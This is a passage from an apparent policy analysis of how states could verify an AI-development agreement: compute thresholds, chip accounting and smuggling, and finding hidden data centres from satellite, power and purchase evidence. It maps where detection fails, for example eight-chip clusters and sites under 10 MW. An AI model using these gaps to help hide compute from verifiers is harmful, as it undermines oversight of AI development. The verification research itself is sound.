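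One estimate of σ for American factories is 0.7. If AI research had the same value, AI progress could speed up to at most about five or six times its present rate. Davidson finds a cap below ten times implausible because AI researchers have options that factory managers lack. For example, they can run smaller experiments, and more efficient training methods let them run more experiments on the same chips.

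A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better methods do not increase the number of those that can be run. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it did not.

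That is a fair point against a strict limit, but total compute grew enormously over the same decade, so the record is not evidence of what happens when compute stops growing. Davidson himself estimates only a 10% to 40% chance that AI research could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

The question was still open in late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimates inconclusive and suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see how their results differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of automated research, omits limits on experimental compute. Without an answer, a verifier who knows how many chips are missing can't calculate the most a hidden project could achieve with them. The uncertainty will grow if AI systems replace human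 researchers.

### How long a hidden project would take

It is much easier to calculate how long a given number of chips would need. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. This is slightly more cautious than the 50% assumed in earlier examples, though experiments may well run below 40%.

| Total computation | 8 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
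|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 3.6 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10²² FLOP | 36 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 99 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 990 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9,900 years | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

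The times assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips, which becomes harder as their number grows.

A small group with eight chips could redo the computation behind half of Barnett's innovations, taking less than four days for each. A state project with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. At a declared laboratory with the same number of chips, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 0.1% of the year's chip-hours.

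### Where proposals put the threshold

Published thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000. The lowest are in the draft treaty, which sets 10²² FLOP for reporting and 16 H100-equivalents for registration. Some proposals would allow training up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Only the lowest of these limits would affect much research. About two-thirds of the innovations Barnett studied used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds took less than 10²² FLOP. MIRI therefore estimates that its own proposed chip controls, even if thoroughly enforced, would stop only about a third of algorithmic innovation. All 36 innovations fall below the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would constrain the largest models but not this kind of research.

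A limit on cluster size also does little to restrict how long the cluster runs. Sixteen H100s running for a year could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the experiments behind each of 35 of the 36 innovations used. Barnett discusses a budget per period as an alternative, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. This would still allow 1.2 × 10²² FLOP a year, and enforcing it would require metering every chip.

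Few organisations come near the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a verifier could examine each one closely. A rule that starts at 16 chips also covers universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, most of which have no interest in frontier AI.

### Why a fixed threshold loses coverage

Estimates differ on how quickly better methods would erode any of these limits. The draft treaty cites a threefold annual fall in required compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about the same figure from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the annual fall was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

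Other estimates are much further apart. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training. For pretraining alone, they cite Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far.

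The consequences for a threshold are easy to calculate. If the compute for a given ability falls r-fold each year, the time until a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁴ is:

Years = log(100) / log(r)

| Annual improvement | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| 2.5-fold | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 13 to 14 months |

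Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* finds gains of roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and tests of general knowledge, but more than tenfold in mathematics and coding. The 60-fold figure describes developers catching up with abilities others have already reached, and it depends on subjective weights for different ability levels. Catching up may still be the relevant case for a verifier, because an evader that wants an ability first seen in someone else's large model is trying to reach it with less compute.

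Progress may also be slower under an agreement. All these rates come from a period when the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains depend on scale, an effective limit on training would slow the progress that erodes the limit. It would hold back the small group in particular, because methods that work mainly in large models help least when run on only a few chips.

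States could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon be too low to enforce. If it had to fall threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 4 × 10²² after three years, and eight H100s could complete a run of that size in less than five months. If it had to fall tenfold a year, the limit would drop to 10²¹ over the same period, and the same chips could complete a run that size in less than four days. Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

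## Counting the world's AI chips

Even a secret data centre needs chips that some company made and sold. If a verifier knew how many AI chips the world's factories had produced and could find most of them at declared sites, the number left over would be the most a secret project could own. This accounting is most useful against the state project, which has to obtain 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### From the factory to the register

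The account is a material balance with chips in place of plutonium:

Unaccounted-for chips = chips made − chips in stock or in transit − chips certified as destroyed − chips found at declared sites

Suppose factories have made a million chips. Makers and shippers still hold 60,000, owners have destroyed 20,000 in front of an inspector, and inspectors find 900,000 at declared sites. That leaves 20,000 unaccounted for. They could be in a secret data centre, but an owner may also have thrown away broken chips without telling anyone, or a distributor may have recorded one shipment twice.

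Journalists have already found such a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the missing 50,000 would be recent models, so Epoch estimates that they equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power, more than the state project has. Epoch treats the gap as possible smuggling to China, but its model allows that none of the chips may have gone there.

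### Who makes the chips

The number of chips made is the easiest entry to check because so few companies are involved. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to Epoch AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few suppliers these companies depend on. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

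With so few sites to watch, monitors could track each new chip until it is installed, as the MIRI draft treaty proposes. If that failed, governments could stop production. Monitors could also compare the records of separate suppliers. A factory that left 10,000 chips out of its reports would still have needed memory for them, so hiding the chips would also require the memory maker's records to be wrong by a matching amount.

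Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Weaker chips need a simpler factory, so a secret one would become more plausible if better methods made those chips useful. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centres a verifier would be looking for. They also expect the supply chain to stay concentrated for some years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is less confident and warns that the time states have to rely on this concentration is shrinking.

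Chinese production is harder to observe from outside. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that the chips made by Chinese companies amount to about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the total. The estimate draws mainly on company reports and Epoch's data, and it is uncertain partly because the chips' performance is uncertain. The gap between the low and high figures is about 540,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five state projects.

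An agreement that included China could send inspectors to Chinese chip factories. However, of the eight plans for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only three include inspections of chip factories, while seven include a registry of chip locations. Without factory inspections, the starting chip count depends on what the makers report.

### What outsiders can already trace

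Epoch estimates from public evidence that makers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, and it could assign 15.7 million of them to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten report both figures as numbers of chips, but the total matches the one Epoch gives in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different because one Nvidia B200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the MIRI draft treaty uses 16-bit, so their units are close but not identical.

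Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute. Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A verifier could therefore check most of the world's AI compute by working with these five companies.

The other 4.5 million are harder to account for. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch counts as one group, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is ten times the state project's stock, which is too high to rule the project out.

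The limit also depends on the traced chips being where their owners say they are. Epoch's ownership data do not show whether they are. Its separate data-centre survey, which covers only the largest sites, has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world's AI compute.

Epoch's figures for who owns the chips cannot be exact because both total sales and each customer's share are estimates. Epoch estimates sales from the makers' revenue and the average price of a chip. It divides Nvidia's sales among customers using analysts' estimates of each customer's share and Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then compares the result with what the customers say they spent on buildings and equipment.

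Analysts' figures implied a share of 11% for Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the fraction of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13% (*Methodology*). The adjustment is sensible, but one percentage point of all Nvidia's compute is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, so even a small change in one customer's share can exceed the state project's entire stock.

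Bookkeeping mistakes can be larger. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under other owners. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

### Chips that the sales figures miss

Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the chips may not start running for months. Assuming a delay of one quarter, the essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million or so would have been in warehouses, on lorries or in half-finished data centres. Epoch AI's figures exclude chips that the makers have not yet sold, according to its *AI Chip Owners*.

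The count also leaves out chips sold before Epoch's data begin, which is 2023 for Google's chips and 2022 for the rest. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock at the end of 2022 was about 560,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of the stock three years later. That is still enough for more than five state projects, though the older chips are awkward to use. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2020, has less than a third of an H100's speed, so the state project would need about 317,000 of them, with far more space and wiring.

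Chips also break. ChinaTalk does not deduct worn-out chips from its estimate, and public evidence on their number is scarce. If 2% of the world's stock failed in a year, about 400,000 H100-equivalents would leave service, and without proof of destruction a verifier could not distinguish them from hidden chips. Under the draft treaty, governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to stop their owners from repairing them and using them elsewhere.

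Other hardware is not counted at all. Epoch leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, but note that changes in training methods are making them more useful for AI. These cards would matter more to a small group than to a state, because a small group could buy more of what it needs in shops.

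### Chips smuggled to China

US export controls provide a rough test of how many chips can leave official channels without outsiders noticing. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The number of chips smuggled into China indicates how far off a count based on official sales could be. The smuggled chips are not evidence of undeclared research, since China has made no declaration that omits them and Chinese law allows people to sell them.

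Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. It first listed the diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of this computing power comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The prosecutors specify that only $510 million worth reached China, and no court has yet ruled on many of the allegations in the list. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for unreported smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

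For its second method, Epoch started from the market inside China and multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Combining the two methods, Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in the country. The range is probably too narrow. Epoch averaged simulated results from both methods, which reduces the spread if their errors are independent, but several cases appear in both sets of evidence. The combined lower limit is higher than the lower limit from either method alone.

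The estimate also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 200,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000 smuggled, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

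Other estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch borrowed much of its market model from Grunewald and Fist's study, so the three results are closer to one estimate with revisions than to three independent estimates.

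New evidence can shift these estimates a good deal. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. If the allegations are true, this one case involved more computing power than the whole state project. US authorities discovered it, which suggests that acquisitions on this scale are hard to keep secret forever. They had blocked some shipments long before the public heard of the case, but by then many of the chips had allegedly gone.

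### How much compute China has

Smuggled chips are only part of China's supply. ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify:

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
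| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its AI models and serve them to users. He too arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after they had finished. Their agreement is more persuasive than the agreement among the smuggling estimates because the two methods are so different. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

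Comparing the supply of chips with the demand from known models could, in principle, reveal a secret project. The project's chips would count towards supply but not demand, so supply would exceed demand. Detecting a gap of 100,000 chips would require both estimates to be accurate to within a few per cent, and they are currently far less accurate than that.

A Chinese government speech, pointed out by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, resembles a declaration. It put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's estimates for the sources of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. The difference is twice the state project's stock, but it is far too small to suggest that any chips are missing, given the ranges in the table.

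The largest entry in the table raises a separate difficulty, which is that a register of chips may not show who uses them. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia for research, a register based on location would list them under Malaysia, and one based on ownership might list them under an American cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute, so an ownership register would mostly show the companies they rent from. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say.

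### How accurate the count would have to be

A 1% error in a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, twice the size of the state project. The older standard for plutonium is stricter, setting the smallest detectable loss at 3.29 times the standard error. With a standard error of 1%, about 665,000 H100-equivalents would have to go missing before a verifier could expect to notice. Detecting the state project would require a standard error of about 0.15%.

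Outside estimates are much rougher than this. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range is also 3.29 standard errors wide, so its width indicates the smallest loss the estimate could reliably reveal. Epoch's range for the chips Google designs for itself is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. An outsider could therefore miss a loss of more than a million H100-equivalents from this category, though Google presumably knows its own stock far better.

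A fixed percentage becomes less useful each year as the world's stock of AI chips grows. If the stock grew 3.3-fold again in 2026, it would reach about 67 million, and 1% of that would be 670,000.

A verifier can make the problem smaller by drawing up a separate balance for each country. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. A one per cent error in that total would be 18,000, and the smallest detectable loss would be about 59,000. An account that accurate would reveal the state project, but it would need reliable figures for chips crossing the border, and smuggling is the least certain part of the estimates for China.

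Estimates based on revenue or market prices could not help detect a small group. In a stock of 20.2 million chips, eight missing chips are one part in 2.5 million. To notice them, a verifier would need to know about each chip individually.

### Registers and location checks

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a central registry. Each advanced chip could also have a unique identifier, either digital or physically marked during production. At a company like Megaspeed, an inspector with such a registry could identify exactly which chips were missing and look for them elsewhere.

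Counting chips is simplest for those that have not been made yet. For existing chips, authorities under the draft treaty would collect several years of sales records from chip and server companies and compare them with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through channels that left a record. The alleged smuggling cases are a reason for caution, because the records in those cases often end at an intermediary.

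A register also has to stay accurate after the chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares ways to confirm a chip's location that the United States could introduce within about a year. Inspectors can visit the site, which is effective but expensive. They can also direct someone through it by video, which costs less but is easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage.

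The cheapest method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server sends a request, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives over fibre five milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A slow reply is ambiguous because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also provides little information about chips in transit or storage, and it cannot find a chip that isn't connected to a network.

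None of this was routine by mid-2026. Avellar reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, had a small budget and outdated technology, and that no system existed to accredit independent auditors. According to Scher and colleagues, current chips would need new firmware, their built-in control software, before authorities could track them in this way. Owners could decline the update, and a capable state could probably defeat it. More secure features would have to be built into new chips and would take years to spread, while older chips remained usable.

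Under the draft treaty, authorities would therefore start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. They would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would have two years to find the rest, down to the limit of 16. Because most chips are in a few large data centres, Scher and colleagues expect the early stages to cover most of them.

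Smaller clusters would not have to register. If they held 1% of the world's AI compute, the register would leave out about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The balance would be the same whether these belonged to 25,000 groups with eight chips each, all within the rules, or to two secret state projects.

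## Finding hidden sites through power, buildings and purchases

A verifier who finds a gap in the chip count knows that chips are missing but not where they are. A large cluster needs a lot of electricity, and its chips turn almost all of it into heat, so the site also needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of which usually stands outdoors. These physical requirements are the main reason to believe the second premise of the argument for detection, that nobody can hide as much compute as frontier research needs.

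### What shows from outside

Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centres from public evidence, looks for three things around a building. Cooling units look from above like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line along the walls. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, although in China it is often indoors. Warehouses and factories can be just as large but do not normally have all three.

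The cooling equipment also gives an idea of how much computing goes on inside:

Electricity for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow stated in a permit. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects its estimate of the electricity a site uses for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

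Permits can settle some of these questions. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US operator normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of the site's generators. Local governments often put these documents online. Other countries have different rules, and a secret state project is unlikely to publish its application.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' announcements with satellite images. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, although according to the study Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Construction yards were already visible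 at the site in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, so a verifier watching the right place has plenty of time to notice a new one.

The same study describes a breach at a known site, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, although the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

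A verifier who checked a declared laboratory this way would probably notice if its site were twice as large as declared. But if the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips can be wrong by 40%, it cannot reveal a hidden project that uses a few thousand of those chips.

### How the signals fade with size

Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what remains visible at smaller sites.

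| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Many large units | Other very large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Several hundred to more than 1,000 known data centres, factories, large campuses |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
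| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building that small is suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 uses chillers instead of towers, and hospitals use the same kind. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with air conditioning like that on 43% of US commercial buildings.

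Power records can shorten a list of suspected sites but rarely identify one by themselves. A data centre draws nearly constant power, whereas most commercial buildings use more by day than by night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run at a steady load. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

They also require help from the electricity company, which a state could withhold to protect its own secret project. A state might not need the grid at all. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so they consider it possible to generate that much power covertly.

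The sizes in the table will change as chips become more efficient. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, 1.6-fold a year, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of the newest chips would need 10 MW in about five and a half years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, describes a data centre with about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. That would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. A secret project that depends on old or smuggled chips would benefit less.

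### The test behind the 10 MW line

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Much of the evidence comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. They report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

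The sample contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be well below 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which matters a great deal in a search. They acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

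No one had hidden the data centres in the sample from a verifier, either. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out a hidden site of that size. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues warn that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find using satellite images, inspections or suppliers' records.

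The premise is therefore plausible, though far from certain, for a state project that puts all its chips in one place. It is false for a small group, because its 8 to 100 chips produce nothing distinctive that satellites could detect.

### Searching without an address

A program can recognise a data centre in an image, but someone still has to give it an image of the right place. Epoch AI, a research institute that works mostly from public sources, has made fast progress in mapping these sites. By November 2026, it put its coverage of the world's AI compute at 45% (with a 90% range of 30% to 78%), up from about 15% a year earlier. Even if coverage were 78%, the map would miss 22% of the world's AI compute. That share of the stock at the end of 2025 was more than 4 million H100-equivalents.

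Most of the missing sites are probably not secret. Epoch focuses on large data centres, mainly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later, and says it may have missed many sites below 100 MW. The state project, at 130 MW, is only slightly larger than that.

Epoch usually starts from something people have said or written, so the map's coverage doesn't measure the chance of finding a secret site either. For example, Epoch learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts then looked for freshly cleared land in the county and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. A search for a Meta data centre in Ohio turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Without news or rumours, the analysts would have had far more land to search.

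The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from ordinary satellite images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Its study recommends using these images mainly to monitor construction at known sites. Heat images might help. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can capture heat images showing details about 3.5 metres across, but the study leaves testing such images on working data centres to future research. Intelligence agencies have better equipment and can take images more often, though how much better they would do is not public.

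### False alarms

Suppose a verifier has a list of 10,000 large buildings, one of which is a secret data centre. If a test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, it produces 100 false leads. Even if the test always flags the data centre, each flagged building has only about a 1% chance of being it.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. *Monitoring Spatial Sustainable Development* (2020) used a program to look for solar panels in 10,000 aerial images of two German cities. The program found 142 of the 209 images that showed panels, but it also flagged 2,277 that did not, often because windows and other grid-like structures looked similar. Only 6% of its alarms were correct. A test may also work much better in one place than in another. In Bonn, the denser city, 40% of all images were false alarms, compared with less than 4% in Düren.

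Retraining can greatly reduce a program's errors if researchers know which buildings it misidentifies. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a program for finding brick kilns in India that sometimes mistook power plants for kilns, since both have chimneys. In a test on 4,738 images of power plants, it made this mistake 33 times. After its developers retrained it on other images of power plants, it made the mistake once. Developers of a program for finding data centres would have to do the same with hospitals, cold stores and every other type of building with similar equipment, in many countries.

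Current general-purpose models for satellite images are still far from that. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well they distinguish ten classes, including data centres. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real examples found with the share of alarms that are correct. The best model scored 0.51 for data centres, compared with 0.29 for a baseline with random features. A score of about 0.5 could mean that a model finds half the data centres and that half its alarms are wrong. The researchers added only a simple classifier to each model, so a program built specifically to find data centres could well do better.

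A search can still succeed if it turns up a hundred false leads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars, so a government could afford a closer look at each building. Electricity records would rule out more buildings, although a cold store might pass both checks because, like a data center, it has large cooling units and a steady load. The hardest step comes at the end, when the verifier has to ask another state to open a building that probably isn't a hidden site.

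### Purchases and payments

A secret site also leaves records with its suppliers. Epoch's cost model assumes that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of electricity used for computing, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and the rest to construction. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $5 billion. A private company would struggle to keep that much out of its accounts, but a large state could divide it among secret budgets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans for AI agreements, and only two include financial intelligence, which means analyzing payments to find hidden activity.

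Purchasing records can reveal quantities of chips too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and came through companies without the usual credentials, as part of much larger contracts. That is about as many chips as the small group would have. But these buyers were established institutions whose purchases left records that outsiders could find. A private group that bought a few servers might leave no such records.

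C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. If each chip cost $30,000, the shipments contained about 450 chips, a tiny fraction of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China. US rules already require exporters to trace who ends up using their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries.

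Developers of US data centres also often hide their identity by working through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, and Meta used one called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, still identified more than 500.

### Iraq's growth media

The best-known successful use of purchasing records was in the investigation of Iraq's biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up such weapons, and it set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq did. Iraq admitted to a small research programme but denied ever producing biological weapons. Inspectors had visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, but Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed.

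By early 1995 the inspectors were concentrating on what Iraq had bought. With leads from governments, they obtained foreign suppliers' records of sales of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which bacteria grow. Hospitals use small quantities to identify infections. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, while its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. That amount would have lasted them almost two centuries, but growth media keep for only a few years. Much of Iraq's supply had also come in drums of 25 kg or more, although hospital laboratories buy small containers because the contents spoil after opening.

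Iraq replied that the large order had been a mistake. The inspectors then drew up, in effect, a material balance. They found about 22 tonnes, which left 17 unaccounted for. Iraq claimed it had sent the missing material to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it in 1991. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for the material and that there was a high risk Iraq had used some of it for weapons.

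On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, including at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial in August, after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The purchasing records had exposed the production, but the weaponisation came to light only after the defection, more than four years after inspections began.

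The growth media were such strong evidence because Iraq's legitimate need was tiny and easy to estimate, and because Iraq could not alter the suppliers' records, which were in other countries.

No purchase is quite as clear a sign of AI work. Companies buy even chips by the million for ordinary business. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many other specialised components and that their suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden sites. The switches and cables that connect thousands of chips, liquid cooling systems and large transformers would all be worth watching, but commercial data centres buy them too. An order would stand out mainly if it did not suit the buyer, for instance if an agriculture ministry bought enough network equipment for 10,000 AI chips.

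A register of clusters, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would make such purchases stronger evidence of a hidden site, because there would be almost no legitimate demand for this equipment outside the registered sites. Iraqi hospitals similarly had almost no legitimate need for growth media in 25 kg drums. Without a register, the same delivery could just mean that a company was expanding.

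Even with a register, purchases would reveal little about a declared laboratory, which needs all this equipment for its permitted work. A small group's order for a single server would look like one from a university department.

### Many small sites

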